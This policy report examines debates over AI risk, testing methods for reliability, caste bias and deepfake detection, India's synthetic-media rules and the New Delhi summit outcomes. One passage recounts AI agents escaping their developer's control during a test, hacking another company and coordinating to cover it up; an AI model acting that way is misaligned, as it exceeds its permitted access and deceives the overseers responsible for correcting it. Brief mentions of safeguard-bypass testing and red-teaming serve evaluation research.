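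Public distrust of AI is therefore a reason to make AI trustworthy only if the government wants better results. If it wants a higher trust score, advertising may be cheaper. UNDP suggests a better standard: whether citizens actually experience protection from harms such as misinformation and bias. Even this misses errors that nobody notices, as when a family blames the illness for harm caused by a wrong dose, so someone also has to measure reliability directly.

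### Observed harm and forecasts

According to the argument from evidence, governments should focus their effort where they can tell whether they are doing any good. Officials can count a harm they can observe, try a remedy and find out whether it worked, but they cannot do this with an extinction that has not happened.

*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) makes a strong version of this case. It argues that after 60 years of AI research, none of the conditions for an AI catastrophe had appeared, while lost jobs, bias and concentrated computing power were plain to see. It cites the absence of recursive self-improvement (AI that repeatedly makes itself more capable) and strategic misalignment (AI that pursues its own aims against its makers). The paper concludes that this long absence calls for a "Bayesian update toward skepticism" about a near-term catastrophe.

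Bayes' rule makes it possible to check how large the update should be. Suppose someone starts with a 10% belief that the danger is real. Let *q* be the chance that no warning sign would have appeared by now even if it is real, and assume for simplicity that no warning would ever appear if it is not. After a period without warnings, the belief becomes

0.1*q* ÷ (0.1*q* + 0.9).

If warnings should have come early, so that *q* is 0.2, the belief falls to about 2%, but if *q* is 0.9, it falls only to about 9%. The lack of warnings is much weaker evidence than it sounds, because for most of those 60 years AI systems could barely hold a conversation, and even someone who believed in the danger would not have expected a warning from them.

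In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, Futrelle (2026) recounts that in July 2026 OpenAI reported that its agents had escaped the company's control during a test and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. Independent researchers later found that about 1,200 agents had coordinated the attack and tried to cover it up. This warning should have worried anyone who had been reassured by the earlier lack of warnings.

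A narrower version of the argument survives. In November 2026, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, still distinguished real safety concerns from extinction claims that she considers unsubstantiated. According to the AI Now Institute's *Press Archives*, she pointed to the rigorous methods of the established field of risk assessment. On this view, governments should regulate agents that break into companies because such break-ins have happened, without assuming that these agents will one day kill everyone. But a forecast danger can become an observed harm within a single summer, which worsens the "evidence dilemma" that Bengio and colleagues describe.

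Relying on observed harm has another weakness, because some people's injuries are much easier to observe than others'. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative writes that disinformation campaigns, biometric surveillance and exploitative data-labeling work fall disproportionately on developing countries and are under-documented there. A government that counted only recorded harm would favor places with good courts and plenty of journalists, and would neglect some of the people the rights argument is meant to protect. The initiative proposed a review of harms and benefits after deployment, led by developing countries and modeled partly on the International AI Safety Report.

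Some critics of the catastrophic focus think governments can manage without forecasts. As Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct their argument, AI becomes dangerous only through human failings such as carelessness, malice or weak regulation, which governments have good reason to correct anyway. Swoboda and colleagues reply that officials may have to study the extreme scenarios to learn which failings matter most. They add that if every possible accident counts as a human failing, the advice to correct human failings is not useful.

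### The charge that talk of extinction serves AI companies

Many critics go further and say that warnings about extinction help the companies that build frontier models. Goudarzi (2023) reported that when executives and researchers signed a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction in May 2023, the linguist Emily Bender compared them to people who shout "Look a monster!" to distract everyone from their own practices, including data theft, energy use, biased systems and the pollution of public information. According to Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), Gebru similarly said in October 2026 that executives market faulty, unreliable systems as superintelligent and lobby for self-regulation to avoid liability under existing laws.

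Swoboda and colleagues set out the argument that talk of existential risk distracts from today's harms. Such talk is supposed to do this by attracting hype and investment, letting technology executives dominate policy discussions, allowing companies to steer public debate toward the future, and leading politicians to legislate for future AI.

Defenders of work on catastrophic risk reply that nobody has shown that talk of catastrophe attracts investment, gives executives more power or distracts politicians from current harms. Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold from its 2022 level to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. Executives were already powerful, and those in the tobacco and energy industries used their influence to play down dangers. Politicians also continued to act on current problems. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several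 bills on deepfakes and other current harms, and vetoed the one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models.

These are reasonable answers about legislation up to 2024. They apply less well to summits, where time is fixed and more time on one subject leaves less for others. Swoboda and colleagues acknowledge that some trade-offs are possible. For example, a government worried about current harms might pay to remove bias from training data, which could do little against an existential risk. Risto Uuk, a co-author, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so the paper does not come from a neutral party. Researchers have also tested by experiment whether fear of one risk reduces people's fear of another.

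The critics also disagree about what the companies gain. Gebru complains that they want to regulate themselves. *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (Goodman, 2026) notes that President Trump and the leaders of several AI companies signed a set of voluntary safety standards at the White House on 29 September 2026, which fits Gebru's account. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) describes nearly the opposite danger, that strict licensing, thresholds based on computing power and costly compliance could shut out small developers and open-source projects, depending on how governments design them. Binding law would address the first problem, but the second may call for lighter rules for small firms. If strict rules and the lack of them both count as proof that companies benefit, no evidence could count against the charge, so a critic has to show who would gain from a particular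 rule.

In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) argues that, whatever tech executives believe, talk of existential risk conveniently lets them avoid addressing known harms. She finds it suspicious that they called for a slowdown in September 2026, just as opposition to data centers and to AI in classrooms was growing. But they also spoke a few weeks after the hacking incidents, which could explain the timing equally well. Futrelle, writing on the same day, noted that some of the loudest warnings had come from employees. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, accused both Anthropic and his earlier employer, OpenAI, of gambling with people's lives. His accusation is hard to explain as marketing, and even when a company does profit from a warning, people still have to find out whether the warning is true.

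### An African agenda that includes extreme risks

One can put everyday harms first without accepting the distraction charge, and Segun and his 24 co-authors do not rely on it. They write that African perspectives have had little influence on AI safety debates and that the social and economic effects of AI may be overlooked as powerful states concentrate on technical questions. Yet they include existential risks in their definition of AI safety, alongside ethical, economic and environmental ones.

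They take their three categories of risk from the 2025 International AI Safety Report: malicious use, malfunction and systemic risk. They do not rank the risks, but their action plan shows which they consider most pressing. It calls for a continent-wide early-warning system for AI-generated fake content and large-scale manipulation of public opinion.

Their reasons are specific to the region. Many African democracies have fragile institutions, more people are getting their information from social media, and false stories can set ethnic groups against each other. In remote areas where the state is barely present, rumors may go uncorrected. Segun and colleagues report that altered audio clips and automated accounts spread false stories during Kenya's 2022 election and worsened ethnic tensions. They therefore propose a system to detect inflammatory stories in languages that few others monitor,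 such as Kiswahili and Oromo, and they want test sets for at least 25 African languages. If a false recording could start a massacre, everyday and extreme harms are hard to separate clearly.

Some of the paper's examples are better evidence about rumors than about AI. People in the Democratic Republic of Congo attacked health workers during the Ebola outbreak of 2018 to 2020, before chatbots were in wide use. The paper also blames deepfakes and AI-generated hate speech for the war in Ethiopia's Tigray region, but one of the news reports it cites is about Facebook's algorithms amplifying hate speech. AI makes false content cheaper to produce, so it may well make an old problem worse, though the paper does not measure by how much.

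The paper covers jobs and the environment under systemic risk. Kenya has almost two million digital workers, according to an industry association, and many African countries have built up call centers and other outsourced services that chatbots could replace. Discarded hardware is also a concern because dumps such as Agbogbloshie in Ghana already take in thousands of tons of electronic waste. Supporters of frontier safety rarely treat job losses or environmental harm as safety problems.

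The extreme risks get less space. The text under the heading "militarization, abuse and loss of control" is mostly about autonomous drones, private military contractors and armed groups that might seize AI-enabled weapons. "Loss of control" there means the wrong people taking over a weapon rather than an AI system escaping its overseers.

Segun and colleagues still want Africa to be able to test frontier models. They propose an African AI safety institute that would do this, as well as test locally developed systems and study risks in the region. Mago and Tewari similarly argue that a narrow focus on existential risk "needs to be complemented" by work on immediate harms.

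Few African countries could start on such tests now. One index assessed 41 of them, and only 11 (26.8%) showed any activity on the safety, accuracy and reliability of AI. Evaluating a frontier model takes a great deal of computing power, and Africa hosts less than 1% of the world's supercomputers. The proposed institute would need to obtain that power before it could evaluate frontier models, but it could begin work on local systems and languages with far less.

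## How reliability, fairness and authenticity are tested

Testing a chatbot's answers in Kiswahili or Hindi takes relatively little computing power, but it requires good questions, people who can mark the answers, and a sensible way to turn the marks into a score. The choice of score matters because the same system can look good on one measure and bad on another. Researchers have published many such tests, and the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection launched at the New Delhi summit, is meant to make them easier to find.

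### Reliability

The simplest measure of reliability is accuracy, the share of questions that a system answers correctly. It depends heavily on which questions the testers ask. Suppose they give the clinic's chatbot 800 questions in English and 200 in Odia, a language of eastern India, and it gets 96% of the English ones and 70% of the Odia ones right. Its overall accuracy is

(0.96 × 800 + 0.70 × 200) ÷ 1,000 = 90.8%.

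If nine in ten of the clinic's patients use Odia, the accuracy they get is

0.1 × 96% + 0.9 × 70% = 72.6%.

The chatbot is the same in both cases, but its error rate rises from about one answer in eleven to more than one in four. Testers therefore need to report results for each language separately, or weight them by the languages users speak.

Tests also need to treat different tasks separately. Bengio and colleagues describe the abilities of leading AI systems as "jagged". At the end of 2025, these systems could answer expert questions in mathematics and science but still had trouble counting objects in a picture or recovering from a basic error in a long piece of work. A high score on a difficult medical exam is therefore poor evidence that a chatbot can read the dose from a photograph of a packet.

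Patients also word the same question differently. To measure consistency, testers write several versions of each question and check whether the answers agree. Suppose two chatbots are each right 80% of the time across five wordings of every question. The first gets the same 80% of questions right however they are worded. The second has a separate 80% chance of being right on each wording, so it answers all five versions correctly for only 0.8⁵, or about 33%, of the questions. The developer of the first chatbot can find the topics it gets wrong and send those patients to a doctor, but this won't work for the second because it can fail on any topic.

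Another measure is how often a system guesses when it does not know. The table compares two invented chatbots on the same 100 questions.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined to answer | Accuracy | Wrong answers as a share of all questions it did not get right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 70 | 30 | 0 | 70% | 100% |
| Chatbot B | 65 | 5 | 30 | 65% | 14% |

Chatbot A gives more right answers than chatbot B (70 against 65), but it also gives six times as many wrong ones (30 against 5). To compare them, testers have to decide how bad a wrong answer is. If each wrong answer cancels *k* right answers, A scores 70 − 30*k* and B scores 65 − 5*k*, so B is better whenever *k* is above 0.2. *k* might be lower than that for crossword clues, but it should be much higher for doses of malaria medicine, where a test that only counts right answers would lead the clinic to buy the worse chatbot.

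Several recent studies apply such measures to Indian languages. *BHRAM-IL* (2025) tests 14 models for hallucinations, which are false or made-up statements presented as fact, on nine types of task in Hindi, Gujarati, Marathi, Odia and English. The largest model is more than 400 times the size of the smallest. Accuracy fell overall when the prompts were in the user's own language instead of English. Models built in India, such as Krutrim2, lost much less accuracy and kept reliably to the right script, but they were weaker on facts.

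A model whose accuracy drops less between languages can still be the worse choice. For example, a hypothetical foreign model might fall from 90% to 75% accuracy when the prompts change to Odia, while an Indian model falls from 65% to 62%. The Indian model performs more evenly across the two languages, but the foreign model still gives better answers in Odia. A health ministry has to consider accuracy in Odia as well as the gap between languages.

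*Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (October 2026) examines open-weight models, which anyone can download, including Google's Gemma 4, Alibaba's Qwen3 and some built for Indian languages. The researchers ran every test through one program that words the prompt, extracts the answer and scores it the same way for each language, so that differences in procedure would not look like differences between models. One test is an Indian-language version of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult competition for school students. The ten scores on this test ranged from 71.39% to 95.28%, and seven were above 90%.

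These are impressive results for mathematics, but they overstate how reliable the models would be for someone who asks once. The measure is "pass@4", which counts a problem as solved if at least one of four attempts is right. If a model had an independent 50% chance of solving each problem on each attempt, its pass@4 score would be

1 − 0.5⁴ = 93.75%.

A model that is wrong half the time can therefore score 94% on pass@4. That metric makes sense for a mathematician who can check four attempts and keep the good one, but the nurse sees only one answer and often cannot check it.

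A mathematics problem also has the same answer in Hindi as in English, which is not true of questions about local food, law or family customs. *Inspect India Evals* (2026), a set of tests published in July, covers Indian cultural knowledge, reasoning in several languages, social bias and the safety of India's digital public services. The paper reports results for five fairly small open-weight models, which all did well on several safety tasks and worse on multilingual reasoning, Indian social bias and cultural knowledge. The paper concludes that tests designed around English cannot show whether a model is ready for use in India. Because it tested so few models, none of them large, it is stronger evidence for that conclusion than for any claim about how the best current models would do.

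### Fairness

Audits of systems that accept or reject people often use two measures of fairness. A system has *equal selection rates* if it accepts the same share of applicants from each group. It has *equal error rates* if the chance that a qualified applicant is rejected is the same in every group, and so is the chance that an unqualified applicant is accepted.

Suppose a bank uses a program to decide on loans. Groups A and B each have 1,000 applicants, of whom 500 are qualified, meaning they would repay. The program accepts 450 of the qualified people in group A but only 350 of those in group B. It also accepts some unqualified applicants, as the table shows.

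| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified people accepted | 450 of 500 (90%) | 350 of 500 (70%) |
| Unqualified people accepted | 50 of 500 (10%) | 150 of 500 (30%) |
| All applicants accepted | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 500 of 1,000 (50%) |

The bank lends to half of each group, so an auditor who looked only at selection rates would miss that it turns away 30% of qualified people in group B, against 10% in group A. When 150 unqualified borrowers in group B fail to repay, against 50 in group A, the bank may later conclude that group B is a bad risk, although both groups started with the same share of good borrowers.

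The bank could fix this by improving the program until it accepts 90% of qualified people and 10% of unqualified people in both groups. With 500 qualified applicants in each group, selection rates would be equal too. The trouble begins when the groups' *base rates*, the shares of applicants who are qualified, are different. Say that 500 of the 1,000 applicants in group A are qualified but only 200 of the 1,000 in group B. The improved program now accepts

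- in group A, 0.9 × 500 + 0.1 × 500 = 500 people, or 50%;
- in group B, 0.9 × 200 + 0.1 × 800 = 260 people, or 26%.

Error rates are equal and selection rates are far apart. No adjustment will remove the conflict. Let *p* be the share of a group that is qualified, *t* the share of qualified people whom the program accepts, and *f* the share of unqualified people whom it accepts. The selection rate is

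*tp* + *f*(1 − *p*) = *f* + (*t* − *f*)*p*.

If error rates are equal, *t* and *f* are the same for both groups, and their selection rates differ by

(*t* − *f*)(*p*_A − *p*_B).

This is zero only if the base rates are equal or if *t* equals *f*. But when *t* equals *f*, the program accepts qualified and unqualified people at the same rate, which is no better than a lottery. Even a perfect program, with *t* = 1 and *f* = 0, would accept 50% of group A and 20% of group B.

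Some auditors prefer to test whether accepted applicants are equally likely to be qualified in each group. The improved program fails this test too. In group A, 450 of the 500 applicants it accepts are qualified (90%), but in group B only 180 of 260 are (69%). A program that made no mistakes would pass this test and have equal error rates. But if a program makes both kinds of mistake at the same rates in both groups, a larger share of the people it accepts will be unqualified in the group with the lower base rate.

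Someone therefore has to decide which measure matters most for a given use, and that choice can't be derived mathematically. If group B has fewer qualified applicants because its members were long shut out of good schools, a government might insist on more equal selection. But in medical screening, treating equal shares of two groups makes little sense when one group has the disease more often.

Error rates depend on who counts as qualified. A bank's data may list a market trader with a steady income but no bank records as unqualified. If the bank's lending program rejects her, an auditor relying on that data will record a correct decision. Comparing selection rates avoids this problem, because an auditor can calculate them without knowing who deserved a loan.

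Chatbots seldom accept or reject anyone outright, so researchers look for stereotypes in their answers. *ImplicitBBQ* (April 2026) uses short stories, each followed by a question. Some stories are ambiguous, so the only justified answer is that nobody can tell, while others contain the facts that settle the question. An item might describe a theft with two suspects and ask who did it. The explicit version names each suspect's group, while the implicit version only gives hints, such as the work each man's family has traditionally done.

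The implicit results were worse for caste than for any other trait tested. In ambiguous stories, the open-weight models had an average bias score of 0.60, ranging from 0.49 for Qwen2.5-7B to 0.71 for Llama-3.3-70B, a model ten times as large. In tests of this design, the score is usually the share of answers that follow the stereotype minus the share that go against it. A model would then score 0.60 if, in 100 ambiguous stories, it blamed the stereotyped person in 70, blamed the other person in 10 and said it could not tell in 20.

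When the story named the caste, scores were lower but still substantial: 0.48 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.41 for GPT-OSS-120B and 0.39 for GPT-OSS-20B. An employer who removes caste from job applications before a model reads them could therefore increase bias if surnames and family occupations remain. Two closed models, Claude 4.5 Haiku (0.23) and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite (0.15), did better on the implicit caste questions. Both are small, cheap versions, and companies have released stronger models since.

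Bias almost disappeared when the story contained the answer, with implicit caste scores ranging from 0.03 to 0.14. The models relied on stereotypes mostly when the story lacked the answer, so a model that acknowledges missing information instead of guessing will tend to be fairer as well as more reliable.

Multiple-choice tests can distort results because a model may favor certain options for reasons unrelated to caste. *IndiCASA* (2025) avoids this by having models continue sentences, such as one that opens with a family's caste and where it lived. A second model, trained to place sentences with similar meanings close together, compares the continuations with stereotyped and counter-stereotyped sentences. Scores range from 0, for no bias, to 100, for the most bias observed. This method is closer to how people use chatbots, but errors in the second model's comparisons can affect the scores.

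### Authenticity

Testing whether people can tell what is real involves examining the AI system that may have made the content, the content itself, and everything that happens to it before it reaches the viewer. Companies and governments rely on four methods.

| Method | How it works | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance record | The camera or editing program attaches a signed history of the file | The history can get lost when someone copies or reposts the file, and most files never had one |
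| Watermark | The AI generator works a hidden pattern into the image, sound or text | Heavy editing can destroy the pattern, and some generators add none |
| Label | A visible or spoken notice tells people that AI made the content | Anyone can crop or cut it out, and a dishonest maker will not add it |
| Detector | A program looks for signs of AI in a file of unknown origin | It misses some fakes and flags some genuine files |

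The best-known standard for provenance records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). *AI Impact Summit Commitments Must Counter 'AI Unreality' in Politics* (Gorman and Jagtiani, 2026) explains that the standard attaches data to an image or video about where it came from, who made it and how they edited it, starting from the moment a camera takes the picture or an AI system generates it. Google's Pixel 10 phone and several makes of camera add such data by default. Adobe's Photoshop lets people include the editing history, and LinkedIn shows it to anyone who clicks on the picture.

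The standard is designed to show what is genuine, so it can do little about the many files that have no record. An old family photograph and a new deepfake may both lack one. Gorman and Jagtiani want news organizations to adopt the standard so widely that content without a record looks suspicious. Until then, a missing record is almost no evidence of anything. If viewers distrusted such content too early, people with cheap phones would suffer most. A valid record does not prove that a scene is honest either, since a camera will sign a picture of a staged event.

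Labels are easier for viewers to understand than hidden watermarks, but they are also easier to remove. NDTV's *How India's 10% Visibility Rule And Permanent Metadata Reset AI Law* points out that people can crop visible marks and edit out spoken disclaimers. Neither method helps against someone who wants to deceive and chooses a generator that adds no labels or watermarks.

Detectors are so attractive to platforms because they alone work without the cooperation of whoever made the content. Their weakness is partly technical. WITNESS, a human-rights organization that helps people use video as evidence, has tested detectors on real cases. The group's *India’s Synthetic Media Rules Build Enforcement on the Wrong Foundation* (2026) reports that results vary between file types and settings, with significant numbers of both missed fakes and false alarms.

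Even a much better detector would perform poorly, because most content is genuine. Suppose a detector is right 95% of the time on both real and fake items, and a platform runs it on a million items, 1% of them fake.

| | Fake items | Real items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as fake | 9,500 | 49,500 | 59,000 |
| Not flagged | 500 | 940,500 | 941,000 |
| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

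The detector catches 9,500 of the 10,000 fakes, but it also flags 49,500 genuine items. Only 16% of its 59,000 alarms are correct, and the rest flag people who posted genuine content.

For half of the alarms to be correct, the detector could flag no more than 9,500 of the 990,000 real items, so it would have to classify 99% of real items correctly. Alternatively, the platform could run a second detector on the 59,000 flagged items. If its errors were independent of the first detector's, it would confirm 9,025 fakes and 2,475 real items, and 78% of the remaining alarms would be correct. In practice, both detectors are likely to misclassify the same blurry, heavily compressed videos, such as those a human-rights worker films at a protest on an old phone, so the gain would be smaller.

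The same detector is much more useful where fakes are common. If a newsroom examines only clips its editors already doubt, and half of them are fake, 95% of the alarms will be correct. Judging how far to trust a detector therefore requires knowing what people will use it on as well as how accurate it is.

### India's labeling rules

India has made several of these methods compulsory. Its Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology issued rules on 10 February 2026 that took effect on 20 February, the day after the date on the New Delhi Declaration. The rules amend 2021 regulations for online "intermediaries", which include social media platforms. The ministry's *Corrigenda* (2026), issued six days later, corrected some references to criminal statutes but did not change the labeling duties.

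The rules apply to "synthetically generated information". *The Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules*, a guide on the Indian government portal Vikaspedia, describes this as audio or visual material created or altered with a computer so that it appears real and shows a person or event in a way viewers would probably take for genuine. The definition excludes obvious cartoons and text, so these rules don't require anyone to tell patients that the clinic chatbot's written medical advice came from a machine. lawweb.in's *India Just Drew a Red Line on Deepfakes* (2026) lists further exemptions for good-faith uses, such as routine editing, teaching materials and translation, provided they do not mislead.

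Companies have the following duties:

1. A service that lets people create or share synthetic material must use technical measures to block unlawful kinds. These include sexual images of children, intimate images published without consent, false documents and deceptive portrayals of real people or events.
2. It must label other synthetic material prominently, with a visible notice or a spoken one at the start of a recording. As far as is technically feasible, it must also embed permanent data with an identifier for the service that made or altered the material, and it may not let users remove the label or the data.
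3. A large social media platform must ask users, before they publish, whether their material is synthetic. It must check the answer by technical means, and add a label if either the user or the check indicates that the material is synthetic.

The ministry's October 2025 draft would have required a visible label to cover 10% of the content. WITNESS reports that the ministry removed this requirement from the final rules, though it still appears in NDTV's headline.

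Platforms must also remove unlawful content within three hours of a court order or a reasoned notice from an authorized official, down from 36. For complaints about nudity or impersonation, the limit has fallen from 24 hours to two. DW, the German broadcaster, notes that officials can order removals under any Indian law, including those on national security and public order. This power therefore extends well beyond fakes. A platform that knowingly leaves prohibited material up risks losing its protection from liability for what its users post.

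Platforms that must check users' answers face the base-rate problem. If the makers of 8,000 of the 10,000 synthetic items in the earlier example of a million declare them honestly, the platform has to find the other 2,000 among 992,000 undeclared items. Its detector will flag 1,900 of them, along with 49,500 genuine items, so fewer than 4% of the alarms will be correct. That share falls further as more users declare honestly. A platform that is penalized for missed fakes but not for wrong labels has an incentive to label all the flagged items as synthetic, including the genuine ones.

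WITNESS objects that the rules give users no right to be told of such a mistake or to appeal. It also criticizes the provenance requirement, because the identifier points to the platform and does not record what AI did to the content. A journalist who uses AI to add subtitles to real footage would get the same kind of mark as someone who invents the footage. The rules also don't require platforms to use a common standard, so one platform may be unable to read another's records. WITNESS has long campaigned for open provenance standards and prefers C2PA, but its argument about detectors doesn't depend on that preference. It accepts that very fast removal is justified for sexual images of children and for intimate images published without consent, since every additional view harms the victim.

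In August 2026 a minister, Jitin Prasada, defended the rules in parliament, saying that clear labels and traceable data let users identify synthetic material easily (IANS, *Govt strengthens framework to curb AI‑generated deepfakes; mandates faster takedown*, 2026). Later that month an official said that the ministry might issue a separate rule requiring platforms to follow its advisories and guidelines or risk legal action (Hindustan Times, *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances*, 2026). Neither statement included figures on how often platforms label the right items.

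### What a model can do after passing

Suppose the clinic's chatbot passes every test: it is accurate and consistent in Odia, admits when it does not know, shows no caste bias, and marks every image it makes. A tester worried about pathogens would still have learned almost nothing about that risk, because nobody has asked the underlying model about pathogens. The tester would need a dangerous-capability evaluation to find out.

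*Inspect India Evals* comes closer than the other studies, because it also tests whether users can prompt a model to bypass its safeguards. But a model that refuses a dangerous request may still be able to fulfill it. This matters particularly for the study's open-weight models, because people who download them can retrain them to stop refusing.

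## What the New Delhi summit adopted on safe and trusted AI

The Indian government lists twelve outcome documents from the New Delhi summit in IndiaAI's *Key Outcomes*. Only one has "safety" in its title, and it is about children. The texts most relevant to the dispute over safe AI are the New Delhi Declaration, a framework for the Trusted AI Commons, a guidance note on AI governance, and the pledges that companies signed.

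### The working group

India organized the summit around seven working groups, called *chakras*. Six dealt with skills, inclusion, energy efficiency, science, access to AI resources and economic growth. Balaraman Ravindran, a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, chaired the seventh, on Safe and Trusted AI.

In the Press Information Bureau's *IIT Madras and IndiaAI Mission to Host Global Conclave* (2025), the government named fairness, accountability and misuse as growing concerns and said the group would work toward transparency, reliability and public trust. It did not specify what it meant by "misuse", which could range from a faked video to a biological weapon, and it did not mention catastrophe or loss of control.

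The group still consulted people who work on frontier risks. It met in Chennai on 11 December 2025. The programme, CeRAI's *Conclave on Safe and Trusted AI* (2025), lists speakers from Anthropic, the British government's AI Security Institute and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build the most capable models.

Brazil, which co-chaired the group with Japan, was trying to change what "safety" covered by bringing development and sovereignty into the discussion, according to Data Privacy Brasil's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). The research organization prepared these slides for a civil-society meeting on 6 February. Data Privacy Brasil argued that the usual approach to safety sidelined existing harms, especially those in the Global South. It wanted the group to cover discrimination, disinformation and decent work, and it complained that existential risk and autonomous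 weapons still dominated the conversation.

At about the same time, supporters of frontier safety made nearly the opposite complaint. Transformer's *India’s AI summit is trying to do too much* (2026), published the week before the summit, objected that safety, the sole focus of the first two summits, had become one subject among many. Abhishek Singh, who runs the government's IndiaAI Mission and helped organize the event, told Transformer that the safety and security of frontier models "remain on the table". He also said conversations had "moved on from Bletchley Park" and that over the previous two years "the worst has not come true".

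Each side thought the other's concerns had prevailed, but the declaration contained very little of either side's vocabulary. Brazil's president had come to argue against the concentration of power among big technology companies, but Brazil did not get what it wanted from the wider summit either, according to Dias (2026), in *How Brazil's AI Governance Vision Got Sidelined at the India Summit*.

### From the AI Safety Commons to the Trusted AI Commons

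Most governments agree that AI should be fair and reliable, but few have the staff, tools or money to find out whether a particular system is. The working group's main product, the AI Safety Commons, was a response to this problem. In December, the group planned it as an open collection of datasets, benchmarks, testing tools, good practices and governance procedures, mainly for countries of the Global South.

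The commons was renamed the "trusted AI commons" shortly before the summit. Data Privacy Brasil still used the old name on 6 February, but Transformer used the new one a few days later, as did governments in the declaration. The word "safe" also disappeared from the subject heading, as the working group was on "Safe and Trusted AI" but the corresponding part of the declaration is headed "Secure and Trusted AI".

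Other governments had already made similar changes. As Singh and colleagues recount, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute days after the Paris summit, and in June 2025 the United States turned its institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Neither country had signed the Paris statement, and India wanted both to sign in New Delhi. A wish to accommodate them, especially the United States, would explain the new wording, but this is inferred from the timing.

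The framework's contents seem to have changed less than its name. CPPR's *India AI Summit*, a commentary from an Indian think tank, describes the framework as a plan for a federated repository, a set of separate collections that people can use together. It would hold evaluation tools, benchmarks, auditing instruments, methods for reducing bias, and guides to red-teaming. Most of these are tools for finding everyday failures. Red-teaming serves both agendas, since a tester can check whether a model gives racist answers or helps with a pathogen.

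India hosts a small secretariat, a steering group meets informally twice a year, and volunteers supply the material. Countries take what they want and adapt it. For example, a health ministry considering the clinic's chatbot could look for a set of medical questions in Odia, have local doctors correct it, and test the chatbot with it. The ministry would not have to publish the result or reject the chatbot if it did badly.

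CPPR gives the example of Nigeria or Tanzania using shared benchmarks to check the fairness of a system the government wants to buy, and calls this a real gain in capacity. It would be, but if a collection offered tests for both equal selection rates and equal error rates without explaining when each is appropriate, a ministry could pick the test that its preferred system passes.

By the end of February, 22 countries and UNICEF had endorsed the Commons, according to CPPR. The countries included Brazil, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Nigeria and Singapore. Nigeria is not on the declaration's list of endorsers, so at most 21 of the 90 countries that endorsed the declaration (23%) also endorsed the Commons.

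The United States endorsed only the declaration, probably partly because it opposes global governance of AI. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, said in New Delhi that his country "totally" rejected such governance. The Commons, however, is a voluntary library of testing tools, which is very different from global governance. By endorsing the declaration, the United States joined other governments in recognizing "the development of" the Commons, but this committed it to nothing.

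### Whether the Commons is operating

There is little public evidence that the Commons has begun work, and most of it dates from the first weeks after the summit. At a summit session on 17 February, the OECD and partners including Mozilla, Mistral AI and Britain's AI Security Institute asked developers to submit open-source AI testing tools by 31 March. The OECD said the submissions would inform the "forthcoming" Commons and that it would add selected tools to its own catalogue. The co-chairs of the Global Partnership on AI, a group of 44 countries that works with the OECD, also promised to contribute, in the OECD's *Summary statement of the GPAI Co Chairs india summit 2026* (2026).

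Global Network Initiative's *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* describes several of the summit's initiatives as still in their early stages. At the end of April, Singh and colleagues were still calling the Commons a proposal and using its old name. Since then, there has been little sign of any ministry using it for testing. The OECD catalogue is older than the Commons and does not depend on it, so the tools that developers submitted in March could be useful even if the Commons never becomes more than a set of links.

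India has made similar offers before. *What India's Push for Global Digital Repositories Tells Us* (Basu, 2026) cites a collection of digital public services that India launched during its G20 presidency and a cybersecurity portal that it has promoted at the United Nations. Basu calls this "repository diplomacy". A shared library lets India act as a leader of the Global South without taking sides in disputes between the United States, Europe, China and Russia. Such a library can help poorer countries, but Basu warns that listing a good practice does not supply the money or technology to carry it out.

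Basu also wants such collections to include criticism of what they list, which is very important for testing tools. If the Commons listed a deepfake detector as "95% accurate" without mentioning its false alarms, a government using it might flag thousands of honest people.

### The guidance note

The working group also produced the Guidance Note on AI Governance. Before the summit, Transformer reported that the group was preparing a "global governance framework for AI", apparently the same document, but few details were available. The declaration mentions only a "voluntary guidance note" and links it to the Commons.

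Data Privacy Brasil reported on 6 February that the note mentioned red lines (things that AI systems must never do, or that people must never do with them) and a role for companies, researchers and civil society in governance. Red lines would have given both camps something they had asked for. Rights groups often want to forbid certain kinds of surveillance, and supporters of frontier safety want to forbid AI systems that copy themselves or help people make weapons. The declaration has no red lines, and Data Privacy Brasil's slides are weak evidence about the adopted note because they described a draft two weeks before governments settled the final texts.

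### What the companies promised

On 19 February, thirteen companies and research groups signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. *The Big Picture* (2026), by the business consultancy The Asia Group, names eleven of them: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI from abroad, and BharatGen, Gnani AI, Sarvam AI and Soket from India. All seven foreign companies had also signed the Seoul commitments on severe risks, which the New Delhi pledges did not cancel, so both sets now apply to them. None of the eleven is Chinese, although China's Zhipu signed at Seoul.

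The signatories promised to study how people use AI and to publish anonymized, aggregated findings by the next summit. According to IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South*, the findings are meant to help governments make policy on jobs, skills, productivity and economic change. Their other promise was to improve the testing of AI systems in different languages and cultures, especially ones that existing tests neglect. The Asia Group expects companies to report progress through existing channels, such as the reporting framework of the Hiroshima AI Process, a voluntary code that began in the G7.

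The table sets these promises beside the main steps of the Seoul commitments.

| | Seoul, May 2024 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the company examines | Severe risks from its frontier models | How people use its AI, and how well the AI works across languages and cultures |
| When | Before release and, where appropriate, before and during training | Usage findings by the next summit; no fixed stage for language tests |
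| Which results are unacceptable | Risk above a threshold that the company sets | None defined |
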